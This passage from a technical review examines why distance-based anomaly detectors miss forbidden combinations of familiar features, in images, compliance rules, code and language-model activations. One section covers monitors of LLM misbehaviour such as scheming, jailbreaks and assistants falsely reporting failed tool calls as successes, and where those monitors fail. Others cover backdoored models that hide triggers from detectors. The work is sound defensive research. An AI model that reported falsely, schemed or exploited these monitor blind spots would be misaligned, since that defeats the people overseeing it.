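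Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025), in *SALAD*, criticise *PUAD* for this loss of spatial information. Their detector first divides the image into part types, such as screws and nuts, without using hand-made labels. It averages the features $g_c$ of each part type $c$ separately and compares them with a mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ from the normal images:

$$S_g=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sqrt{(g_c-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(g_c-\mu_c)}$$

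This is again a Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the $K$ part types. Because each type has its own term, the score cannot detect a mismatch between two parts that both look normal, unless the features of one already reflect the other. SALAD combines this distance with EfficientAD and a network that checks the map of parts for errors. Removing the Mahalanobis term lowered the score on logical anomalies by 2.9 percentage points, and removing the map network lowered it by 3.5.

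### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*LogiCo* detects wrong arrangements without relying on distance to normal examples. It uses text prompts to label each patch with a part name, then replaces the patch's vector with the average vector for that part in the image. This keeps the layout and discards surface detail. A network trained on deliberately corrupted layouts learns to restore the normal patch vectors, and the score is the cosine distance between the restored and actual vectors. A second network detects wrong quantities in the map of part labels. SALAD also trains on artificial violations. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) builds them from features when someone supplies the rule.

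By contrast, *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses distances throughout and trains nothing. It combines two nearest-neighbour searches over set summaries, two PatchCore memory banks, and a count of parts from a pretrained segmentation network. Each score is first divided by its 99th percentile on normal images, so a value above 1 is unusual for any of them.

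The counting score adds up how many standard deviations each count is from its average in normal images, and gives less weight to counts that vary across those images. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance over the same counts did only slightly better than chance, possibly because each part is counted at five confidence thresholds. The five counts are nearly redundant, so inverting their covariance matrix would magnify small counting errors.

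The table compares published AUROCs in percent. CSAD, a 2024 method, also stores normal examples, but as histograms of the parts in each image.

| Method | What it measures | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance from each patch to stored patches | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| GCAD | Disagreement between networks on the same image | 86.0 | 80.7 |
| *Set Features* | Distance between summaries of whole images | 91.2 | 85.5 |
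| *PUAD* | Distance from the average feature vector, plus EfficientAD | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| CSAD | Distance between part histograms, plus reconstruction error | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| SALAD | Distance for each part type, plus a part-map network and EfficientAD | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Distances over patches and set summaries, plus deviations in counts | 89.0 | 95.9 |
| *LogiCo* | Reconstruction error, plus a part-map network | 96.5 | 96.0 |

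The leading methods are too close to rank reliably. When Zhang and colleagues reran SALAD, its logical score was 91.7%, not the published 96.5%, and CSAD's was 92.6%. With more precise part maps, *LogiCo* averages 96.7% over both kinds of defect, while SALAD averages 97.2% with maps that depend on hand-labelled examples. The table does show that distance finds many logical defects when applied to whole images or parts. The methods also use different underlying networks, so what they compare does not fully explain the gap between PatchCore and *Set Features*.

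Checks for arrangement can also cause false alarms. On MVTec AD, the two memory banks of Li, Yu and colleagues reached 99.1% on their own, but the full detector reached only 78.4%. In *VID-AD*, a newer dataset with distracting changes in appearance, Nakata and colleagues (2026) show EfficientAD responding strongly to a normal image and failing to localise a missing screw clearly.

### Counts and matches, but no parity

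Most rules in LOCO are counts, conjunctions or matches. A correct screw bag holds a fixed number of each part. The pushpin rule is a conjunction, because a box is correct when every compartment is, so a detector can check the compartments one by one. The juice must match its icon, and the cable must match its connectors. With two juices and two icons, the match would be an XOR of two features, which a covariance matrix can capture. None of the five products has a parity rule over three or more features.

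Every correct bag in LOCO has two washers, so a detector that can count them can flag a bag with three by its distance from the average. Suppose instead that any even number were correct, and that bags with zero, two and four washers were equally common. The average would still be two, but a faulty bag with three would be closer to it than a correct bag with four. Good results on LOCO therefore show that a detector represents the arrangement of parts, but not that its distances would separate correct from faulty bags under a parity rule.

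Counting parts is difficult in practice. On the breakfast box, *LogiCo* without its quantity network scored 99.3% on missing parts and 98.6% on misplaced ones, but 90.1% on wrong counts. Adding the quantity network raised the score on wrong counts to 99.5%. On the screw bag, the detector of Li, Yu and colleagues scored only 77.2% on logical defects. Its segmentation network found different numbers of nuts in two normal images with identical parts.

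### Interactions in ordinary image classifiers

No comparable benchmark exists for the networks in most OOD research, which classify ordinary photographs. Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead measured how far such networks rely on combinations of image regions. Let $v(x_T)$ be the network's output when only the regions in a set $T$ are visible and average values cover the rest. For a known image class with predicted probability $p$, the output is $\log(p/(1-p))$. The interaction of a set of regions $S$ is

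$$I(S\mid x)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

For two regions, the interaction is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$, the part of the output that appears only when both are visible. If the two regions form a dog's ear, for example, the interaction is the effect of showing the whole ear minus the separate effects of showing each half. The number of regions in $S$ is the interaction's order, and the interactions of all orders add up to the network's output.

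If the output is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible (XOR), the formula gives each region an interaction of 1 and the pair −2, which matches the familiar expression $a+b-2ab$. For parity over more regions, a set of $k$ regions has an interaction of $(-2)^{k-1}$, so the largest sets have the strongest interactions. But an AND of many regions is a single high-order interaction, so finding high-order interactions in a network is not evidence that it computes parity.

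Cheng and colleagues trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, either normally or with one of four methods designed to improve OOD detection. They tested the networks on Tiny-ImageNet, house numbers, textures and whichever CIFAR set they had not used for training. All four methods increased the relative strength of interactions among more than three-quarters of an image's regions, and reduced the relative strength of interactions among fewer than a quarter.

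One experiment tested whether complex (high-order) interactions matter for detection by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty compares the network's outputs with fewer and more regions visible, and minimizes what the change between them reveals about the class. Suppressing high-order interactions lowered the average AUROC by 15 to 27 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset, while suppressing low-order ones changed it by between −3.0 and +1.3 points. This is good evidence that the networks' OOD detection depends on complex interactions, although the penalty may also have made the networks worse classifiers, which could account for some of the drop.

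Cheng and colleagues then asked why near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. They averaged each interaction over each group of images and compared the results with the ID averages. Their similarity measure divides the total overlap of the two sets of interactions by their combined strength, counting positive and negative effects separately. The near-OOD images (Tiny-ImageNet and the other CIFAR set) were much more similar to the ID images than the far-OOD images (house numbers and textures) were. The four training methods reduced the similarity for both groups.

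The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between group averages. Photographs of similar objects would probably be similar by many other measures too. The interactions also describe the classifier's output, not distances between embeddings, and none of the OOD sets consists of forbidden arrangements. In a picture of a mismatched cable, the interaction between cable and connector is nonzero only if the output depends on the two together. A classifier that identifies the connector from its ports alone may have no such interaction, in which case this measure would not distinguish the faulty picture from a correct one either.

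## Text, code and language-model activations whose label depends on context

With text, the rule can change from case to case, whereas the image benchmarks use fixed rules, so a bag with three washers is always faulty. The same bank record can comply with one regulation and break another, so its label depends on the combination of record and regulation. This lets researchers build an XOR test from ordinary language.

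### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Compliance detectors check a language model's output against written rules, such as data-protection law or company policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether such detectors use the rule at all. Its benchmark has 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. In one template, the rules set the balance below which a bank may apply lighter checks to a dormant account, and both scenarios describe a dormant account that holds $2,500.

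| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | violation | compliant |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | compliant | violation |

If the first rule and the retail account are coded as 0, and the second rule and the institutional account as 1, a case is compliant exactly when the XOR of the two values is 1. A numerical comparison determines each label, so the labels are not open to dispute. Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label on its own. As a check, Sadhu and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the rule, the scenario or both. Its AUROC for telling violations from compliant cases was exactly 0.500 each time.

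An earlier test by the same group shows why the crossing matters. It paired each of 208 scenarios with one permissive rule and one prohibitive rule. A logistic probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, reached an AUROC of 0.874. But every prohibitive rule produced a violation, so the probe could succeed by recognising prohibitive wording alone. On the crossed benchmark, a logistic probe on the same model's activations scored 0.507.

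Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a detector labels all four cells of a template correctly. Guessing each label at random would do this 6.25% of the time, but a detector that adds one number for the rule to another for the scenario never can. Its scores for the two violations have the same sum as its scores for the two compliant cases, so no threshold separates the two classes. The highest and lowest of the four scores also belong to the same class, which makes the AUROC within the template 0.5. A detector that gives all four cells the same label also gets 0%. A result near 0% is therefore evidence that a detector is not combining rule and scenario.

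### A score that compares two centroids

Most of the audit uses a detector that Sadhu and colleagues designed to be cheap enough to run many times, the Internal Compliance Score. It takes the language model's activation $a$ at the last token of the text. From a set of labelled examples, which can be as small as ten pairs, it computes the mean activation $\mu_+$ of the compliant texts and the mean $\mu_-$ of the violations. The score is the projection of $a$ onto the direction from $\mu_-$ to $\mu_+$. With a threshold halfway between the means, this amounts to choosing the nearer of the two centroids, because

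$$\lVert a-\mu_-\rVert^2-\lVert a-\mu_+\rVert^2=2\,\langle a,\;\mu_+-\mu_-\rangle+\lVert\mu_-\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2$$

The score doesn't measure novelty, even though it is computed from distances. An activation can move any distance at right angles to the line between the centroids without changing its score, so a completely unfamiliar text can get the same score as a clearly compliant one.

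Refitting the score to the crossed benchmark does not help, and the centroids again explain why. If an activation is the sum of a vector for the rule and a vector for the scenario, the two violations have the same mean as the two compliant cases, just as the two XOR classes on the unit square share the mean (0.5, 0.5). The direction between the centroids is then only noise. A refitted score on Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.502.

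### Results on the crossed benchmark

The audit also covered guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard use fixed lists of harms and never receive the rule, so they could not pass, but Latent Policy Guard does receive it. The audit also included the detector from *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far an activation lies from those of compliant texts. Llama-3.1-8B acted as a judge, either giving its verdict in a single token or reasoning step by step first.

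| Detector | AUROC | All four cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, fitted to other compliance data | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe fitted to the crossed benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Distance from compliant activations (Rachmil and colleagues) | 0.498 | 0% |
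| Judge, single token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The best probe was a small neural network on the activations of Qwen3-8B. The 95% confidence interval for the share of templates it labelled entirely correctly, 7.4% to 16.1%, lies above the guessing rate, so these activations contain some information about the interaction. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, every refitted probe performed at chance. Probes on LLaMA-2-13B recovered XORs of simple features almost perfectly, probably because that task is easier. To label the bank account, a model must identify the account type, find the matching limit in the rule and compare it with the balance.

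The reasoning judge shows that the benchmark is solvable. It scored 74.4% on a random sample of 40 templates, with a 95% interval of 58.9% to 85.4%. (Both figures match 29 successes out of 39, so the count probably omits one template.) But the judge used more computation than the single-token version, and Sadhu and colleagues tried only one prompt and one random seed. They conclude that reasoning can solve the task but do not claim that it is necessary.

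Except for the detector by Rachmil and colleagues, these systems classify violations and do not measure how unfamiliar an input is, so their failures are wrong labels, not missed OOD inputs. These failures are still relevant to distance-based detection, because a detector that uses the same activations has the same information. If a probe trained on labelled examples reaches only 0.67, a distance score without labels is unlikely to do much better.

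### Deleting and swapping the rule

Sadhu and colleagues call the failure rule blindness. They first found it on an existing dataset of rules and cases in 20 regulatory domains, where the Internal Compliance Score had an average AUROC of 0.952. Refitting it without the rules gave 0.955, and so did replacing each rule with one from another domain. None of the 20 domains showed a significant drop. Removing the scenario and keeping the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563. (A random direction, given the same search for the best layer, averaged 0.527 on the rules alone, so the rules by themselves revealed very little about the labels.)

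The deletion test alone doesn't prove that a detector cannot use a rule. On this dataset, word frequencies without the rule reached an AUROC of 0.931, so the label can largely be predicted from the scenarios, and a good detector could do well without using the rule.

The rule-swap test is stronger evidence that Latent Policy Guard hardly uses the content of the relevant rule. The test used 200 violations from the crossed benchmark, each with the broken rule and four irrelevant ones, and the guard flagged 182. Removing the broken rule changed only 44.5% of those verdicts to safe. Replacing it with the template's other rule, under which the same scenario is compliant, changed just 7.1%. Shuffling the list of rules, which should have no effect, changed about as many (7.5%). Yet the guard could find the relevant rule, giving its correct list position 91–95% of the time.

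### A novelty score that keeps only the largest directions

The detector by Rachmil and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of this article's question in text. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix of activations from compliant exchanges, keeps the 15 directions $u_i$ with the largest variances $\lambda_i$, and measures the distance

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{15}\frac{\big(u_i^{\top}(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}}$$

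This is a Mahalanobis distance without the low-variance directions, where a rule that every compliant example obeys would tend to show up. In the noisy cable example, the forbidden pairing 01 had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 50, all of it in the low-variance direction. If the detector keeps only the other direction, that distance falls to 0 while the legal pairings stay at about 1, so the forbidden pairing looks more normal than either legal one.

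On DynaBench, a set of conversations paired with company policies, the method achieved an F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms) of up to 86.0%. It is doubtful that the method needed the policies to do this, because Sadhu and colleagues found that word frequencies in the conversations alone separate the test cases with an AUROC of 0.982. However, these word-frequency patterns did not transfer from the benchmark's own training set to its test set, so a detector fitted to other data may not have exploited them.

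The 0.498 on the crossed benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sadhu and colleagues used the reference statistics and thresholds published by Rachmil and colleagues without refitting them. The compliant cases were therefore about as far outside the reference distribution as the violations. A fairer test would fit the reference statistics to compliant cases from some templates, then score both compliant cases and violations from others. Even then, a covariance between account type and limit would not be enough, because other templates involve different categories and limits. The activations would need a direction that represents "this case satisfies this rule", and the weak results of the refitted probes suggest that any such direction is faint at best.

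### When a small patch changes the label

Changing a few characters of code can make an unsafe function safe. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens used this property in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (October 2026) to study how a classifier's errors relate to embedding distance. They collected 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a vulnerable version with its patched counterpart. The test set of 845 pairs included ordinary held-out pairs and three kinds of shift: new types of patch, new projects, and vulnerabilities from a later year.

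The main classifier, a language model for code called CodeBERT, was trained to separate the vulnerable versions from the patched ones. It was right 61.4% of the time, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was right 62.7% of the time.

Each test function's score was its cosine distance to the nearest training function, after the embeddings were rescaled by their covariance. The best version of this score separated shifted from ordinary functions with an average AUROC of 0.739 over the three shifts. Using 100 neighbours instead of one lowered the best average to 0.598, which fits the earlier warning about large values of *k*. A simplified Mahalanobis score that ignores correlations reached only 0.547.

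CodeBERT's accuracy fell with distance from the training data, from 83.4% on the nearest tenth of the test functions to 47.9% on the farthest tenth. But distance was a poor way to identify individual errors, since a random misclassified function was farther away than a random correctly classified one only 59.3% of the time. When Ievtushenko and colleagues kept only the nearest three tenths of the functions, accuracy was still just 71.6%.

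CodeBERT's performance also depended on the kind of shift. It scored higher on functions from the later year (57.4%) than on functions from new projects (51.7%), even though the later-year functions were the farthest from the training data on average.

Results within pairs are more informative, because the two members share most of their code. Labelling each member by a separate coin flip would get both right in 25% of pairs. The classifier got both right in 39.5% of ordinary pairs, 22.5% of pairs with a new type of patch, 19.8% of pairs from the later year and 18.9% of pairs from new projects.

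The values below 25% probably arose because the classifier usually made the same prediction for both members of a pair. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead interpret them as systematic misreading of the patches. Since the members of a pair have opposite labels, identical predictions mean that exactly one is correct. With an accuracy of 51.7% and 18.9% of pairs fully correct, this must have happened in 2 × (51.7 − 18.9) ≈ 66% of the pairs from new projects. The same calculation gives 75% for the later year. When the predictions differed, both were correct in 55% of the pairs from new projects and 80% of those from the later year.

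Distance from the training data cannot fix this. Two nearly identical functions usually have similar distances, so the score may indicate that a pair is difficult but not which member has the wrong label. The neighbours' labels are more useful. Patched functions were more likely to trigger a false alarm when vulnerable training functions lay closer to them than patched ones did. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the tenth of patched functions where this imbalance was smallest to 58.8% in the tenth where it was largest. These false alarms resemble nearby errors under parity, where the closest training examples have the opposite label, but here the effect is only a tendency. The best neighbour measure ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.636.

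The dataset surely contains interactions, but it does not isolate them. A bounds check makes code safe only if it matches the memory access it protects, whereas other patches may replace a risky function with a safer one, which a single word could reveal. The results by type of flaw fit the idea that interactions are harder. Accuracy was 72.2% for writes outside a buffer and 54.2% for use after free, where the program accesses memory it has already released, even though the average distance was almost the same. Finding use after free requires relating two operations that may be far apart in the code. However, the inputs were often short excerpts, which may have cut out one of the two operations.

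### Monitors that look for unfamiliar conversations

Some monitors for language models measure novelty. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, and tested them on seven kinds of failure that this set excludes.

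They combined each guard with one or two novelty scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-token activation from the activations of safe training conversations. The second is perplexity, which measures how surprising a conversation's words are to a language model trained on safe ones. The combined score is

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the percentage of bad conversations that each monitor caught, for guards built on the model Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of familiar safe ones.

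| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

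Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7% for the three monitors, but these include a set of familiar unsafe conversations. The averages over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. Novelty scores help, though most of the gain comes from failures that the guard already caught fairly often.

The false reports about tools come closest to an interaction. In some of these conversations, a software tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the task succeeded. A success message is normal after a success, and an honest apology can follow an error, so the report is false exactly when the claim and the result disagree, which is an XOR. But the test set covers only one of the four combinations of claim and result. According to Feng and colleagues, tool calls in the training data always succeed, so the error message is unfamiliar by itself.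 A detector could therefore flag these conversations because of the error, without comparing it with the assistant's claim. Adding honest reports of the same errors to the test set would show whether it does this.

The monitors missed nearly all of these conversations, including whatever was new about the errors. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's failure to averaging, since only a few words in such a conversation are surprising and the many ordinary ones outweigh them. They suggest that the Mahalanobis score fails because the guard's activations lose distinctions that were irrelevant in training. In a plot of the two leading principal components, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis score brought the largest relative gains for failures far from that line, such as insecure code, but it still found hardly any of them.

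The benchmark also shows that novelty has little to do with harm. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the restricted training set, and the guard with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without changing the detection of real failures. So a few examples can be enough to stop a distance detector from flagging a new language. A new combination of familiar features might need far more, since each legal combination may need its own examples.

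### Distance from ordinary safe prompts

A much more favourable result for distance comes from Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that a safety filter should learn what ordinary safe requests look like and flag everything else. Their method, T3, embeds about 40,000 harmless prompts with three different text encoders. Around each of these reference prompts it draws a ball that reaches to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. It then computes four statistics for a new prompt:

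- whether the prompt falls inside any reference ball
- how many reference balls contain it
- what share of the reference prompts falls inside a similar ball around the new prompt
- whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all

A density model fitted to these statistics on safe data gives the final score.

On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, one version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. At the threshold that caught 95% of the toxic texts, it flagged between 2.0% and 18.6% of the safe ones. The relative Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65 on the same collections, perhaps because it cancels whatever the classes of safe text have in common. In a simpler demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance had 0.733.

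Little in these tests requires detecting an interaction. The toxic texts came from each benchmark, but the safe ones always came from the same kinds of instruction data as the reference prompts. Several of the benchmarks consist of social-media posts, so a detector could succeed by distinguishing posts from instructions. The comparison does not include harmless posts from the same sources, so it cannot show how much of the success comes from detecting harm and how much from detecting style.

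T3 did worse where harmful requests look ordinary. On XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are short, plainly worded questions, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.58. The method would probably also struggle to tell apart a safe and a harmful text that differ by a single word, the equivalent of a vulnerable function and its patch. Both texts would usually lie in the same dense region of ordinary language.

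T3's results on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that safety filters tend to mistake for harmful ones, suggest that it responds to more than topic and style. At the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts, the better version of T3 flagged 22.2% of the harmless ones, while the older OOD scores in the comparison flagged at least 68.8%. Embeddings from modern text encoders evidently capture some of the context that makes a dangerous-sounding request harmless. But OR-Bench does not cross request and context as Sadhu and colleagues crossed scenario and rule, so it can't show whether the encoders combine request and context or only respond to reassuring words.

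### Familiar answers from unfamiliar processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, even when the input and the answer both seem normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea for the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty shortcut when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and then had to separate the two groups on hard questions with unseen names.

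The Mahalanobis score on the models' activations had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Results varied widely between tasks. The next table gives the AUROC for some of the tasks, averaged over all the detectors in the study.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
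| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere and implication tasks, which explains the poor results there, since a detector had little difference to find. But it did learn the difference on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors were close to chance there too. Changing the score seldom helped. The results of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

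It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. On many questions, the faulty shortcut happens to give the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree. The Mahalanobis score did slightly better on these questions, with 0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral and 0.750 against 0.712 on Llama, whereas detectors that picked up wrong answers should have done worse. The detectors may have recognised the type of name, or the model may use the shortcut internally even when it leads to the right answer. Detection on Mistral was usually easier, and on several tasks much easier, with only the two names Alice and Bob than with the larger groups, which supports the first explanation.

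In either case, a single feature determines the anomaly. A Bob-like name makes a prompt anomalous whatever the question is, so the experiment contains no feature interaction. In an XOR version, the model would use the shortcut only for certain pairings of name and topic, and the trusted data would include every name and every topic.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method that tests whether a model handles a new input in the same way as a small set of trusted inputs, without using the positions of activations. The method makes slight random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags any input whose loss does not move with that of any trusted input. On BackdoorBench, a collection of image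 classifiers with hidden triggers planted during training, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on language models trained to hide such triggers from detectors that inspect activations.

In principle, the method could separate inputs that lie close together in the embedding but pass through different mechanisms. The reported tests cover hidden triggers, adversarial examples and OOD inputs, but not forbidden combinations of familiar features. The method also works only if the model processes the unusual input differently. If a classifier doesn't use the check bit of an eight-bit string, a violation and the legal string that differs only in that bit produce the same output under every change to the rest of the network. Their losses for the same label then change identically, and the method accepts the violation, as a distance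 score would.

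## Detectors that check parts and their combinations

A detector can recognise the parts or properties of an input separately and then check whether they belong together, instead of measuring one distance in an embedding. In the simplest version, one network classifies an object's shape, another classifies its colour, and a table lists the pairs that occurred in training. Suppose the normal objects are red circles and blue squares. If circle and red count as 0, and square and blue as 1, an object is faulty exactly when the XOR of its two values is 1. The table contains two of the four possible pairs. The detector flags a blue circle because that pair isn't in the table, even if the object's embedding is close to those of normal objects.

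The table works only if the colour network responds to colour rather than shape. As with the connectors and their cables, a network trained only on normal objects could infer one property from the other. It would then label a blue circle red, and the circle would pass the table check. Preventing this requires other training images in which shape and colour vary independently.

Published methods for real photographs replace the table of pairs with stored layouts, collections of object labels or written rules.

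### Comparing the layout of parts

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoOD, a method that checks both the parts of an object and their arrangement. CoOD uses CLIP without further training and needs a list of class names. A language model lists a few visible parts for each class in advance, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. Given an image, CoOD finds the regions that most affect CLIP's match with a class name, crops the image to the object and makes a soft mask for each part. The more strongly a pixel belongs to the handle, for example, the less it counts towards the body. CLIP then embeds each part with the rest of the image blurred.

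The Component Shift Score measures whether the parts look familiar. For a class $y$ with the set of parts $\mathcal P_y$, it multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability of its parts, and keeps the best class:

$$\mathrm{CSS}(x)=\max_y\;P(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal P_y|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P_y}P(p\mid x_{y,p})$$

Here $x_{y,p}$ is the image with everything except part $p$ blurred. If the classifier mistakes a bucket for a basket, the texture of the bucket's body should lower this score.

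The Compositional Consistency Score measures whether the parts are in the right places. CoOD stores 1% of the training images, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. It takes up to four typical patches from each part of the test object and pairs them with similar patches in a stored image of the same class. It then finds the affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) that best maps one set of positions onto the other. After trying every stored image of the class, it keeps the one that fits best and averages over the matched pairs $\mathcal K$:

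$$\mathrm{CCS}(x)=\max_y\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}e^{-\lVert \mathcal M(e_i)-e_j\rVert^2}\,\langle z_i,z_j\rangle$$

Here $e$ denotes a patch's position, $z$ its embedding and $\mathcal M$ the transformation. Suppose every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The score is 0.9 with a perfect fit, but it falls to 0.76 if the handle's patches, a quarter of the total, end up one unit away from their partners. CoOD adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.2 to 0.5 on the second, and flags images with a low total. The second score still relies on a nearest-neighbour search, but it compares layouts instead of whole embeddings.

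To test the method on wrong arrangements, Liu and colleagues generated pictures with a diffusion model, using prompts that asked for a surreal prototype of an object with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. They made the ID pictures with the same random seeds, but with a normal position in the prompt. They then removed pictures in which the part itself looked substantially different. Another test uses real photographs from groups of ImageNet classes that share parts, such as unicycles, tricycles and mountain bikes, and each class serves as the ID class in turn. The OOD classes in this test are new categories rather than forbidden combinations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the classes differ in more than arrangement.

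| Detector | Generated pictures: AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet groups: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 59.6% | 92.0% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| Energy (a smooth version of the highest logit) | 59.1% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 82.1% |
| Match with class names (MCM) | 54.5% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| ViM | 76.3% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 89.3% |
| CoOD-F, a fast version | 81.1% | 58.0% | 64.6% | 83.4% |
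| CoOD | 94.2% | 46.4% | 75.4% | 66.7% |

The comparison does not include the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score. The closest method it includes is ViM, which combines the classifier's logits with the length of the embedding's component outside the main directions of the training data. ViM had the lowest FPR95 of the 14 rival detectors on the generated pictures. This fits the earlier examples, where a broken rule changed the embedding in directions that normally vary little. On the ImageNet groups, however, ViM did worse than the logit scores.

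CoOD's arrangement score cannot account for all of its large lead on the generated pictures. CoOD-F, which compares the embedding of the whole image with the names of the parts without locating them, still reached 81.1%. Either the parts changed in appearance when the diffusion model moved them, or CLIP's embedding of the whole image already reflects the odd arrangement. The results on birds also suggest that much of CoOD's performance comes from recognising parts. When the OOD images showed unfamiliar species, naming a single part, which leaves no combination to check, raised the AUROC from 75.4% to 95.8%. Naming four parts raised it only to 96.6%.

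CoOD would probably miss the blue circle because it looks for parts, and colour is not a part. Liu and colleagues leave colour to future work. The patch embeddings may record colour, so a blue circle might match the stored red circles badly. But the score uses only the best-matching class, and the blue circle could match the stored blue squares well if an affine transformation maps its few patches onto theirs. Such a transformation can map any three points that aren't on a line onto any other three, so the arrangement score rules out few arrangements for an object with only three compact parts. The full method is also slow, at about 1.5 images per second on the test machine, compared with 89 for the match with class names.

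### Counting which objects appear together

Some wrong combinations involve several objects in a scene. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) argues that classifiers miss these because of simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on easily learned local cues and overlook more complex relationships. In the paper's example, a classifier that has learned dogs but not sharks is given a picture of both in the sea. It focuses on the dog and predicts its class with 52.9% confidence. With the paper's method, OCO, the confidence falls to 20.8%.

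OCO divides the features of an image among six vectors called slots, which compete for regions and so tend to settle on different objects. A classifier gives each slot a label, and the sum of the slots' outputs determines the label of the image. OCO trains the slots both to predict the correct image label and to reconstruct the image's features. For each training image, it then counts how many slots received each label, for example "dog 4, cat 2". It stores every set of counts with at least two different labels in a table, where "dog 3, cat 3" is a separate entry from "dog 4, cat 2".

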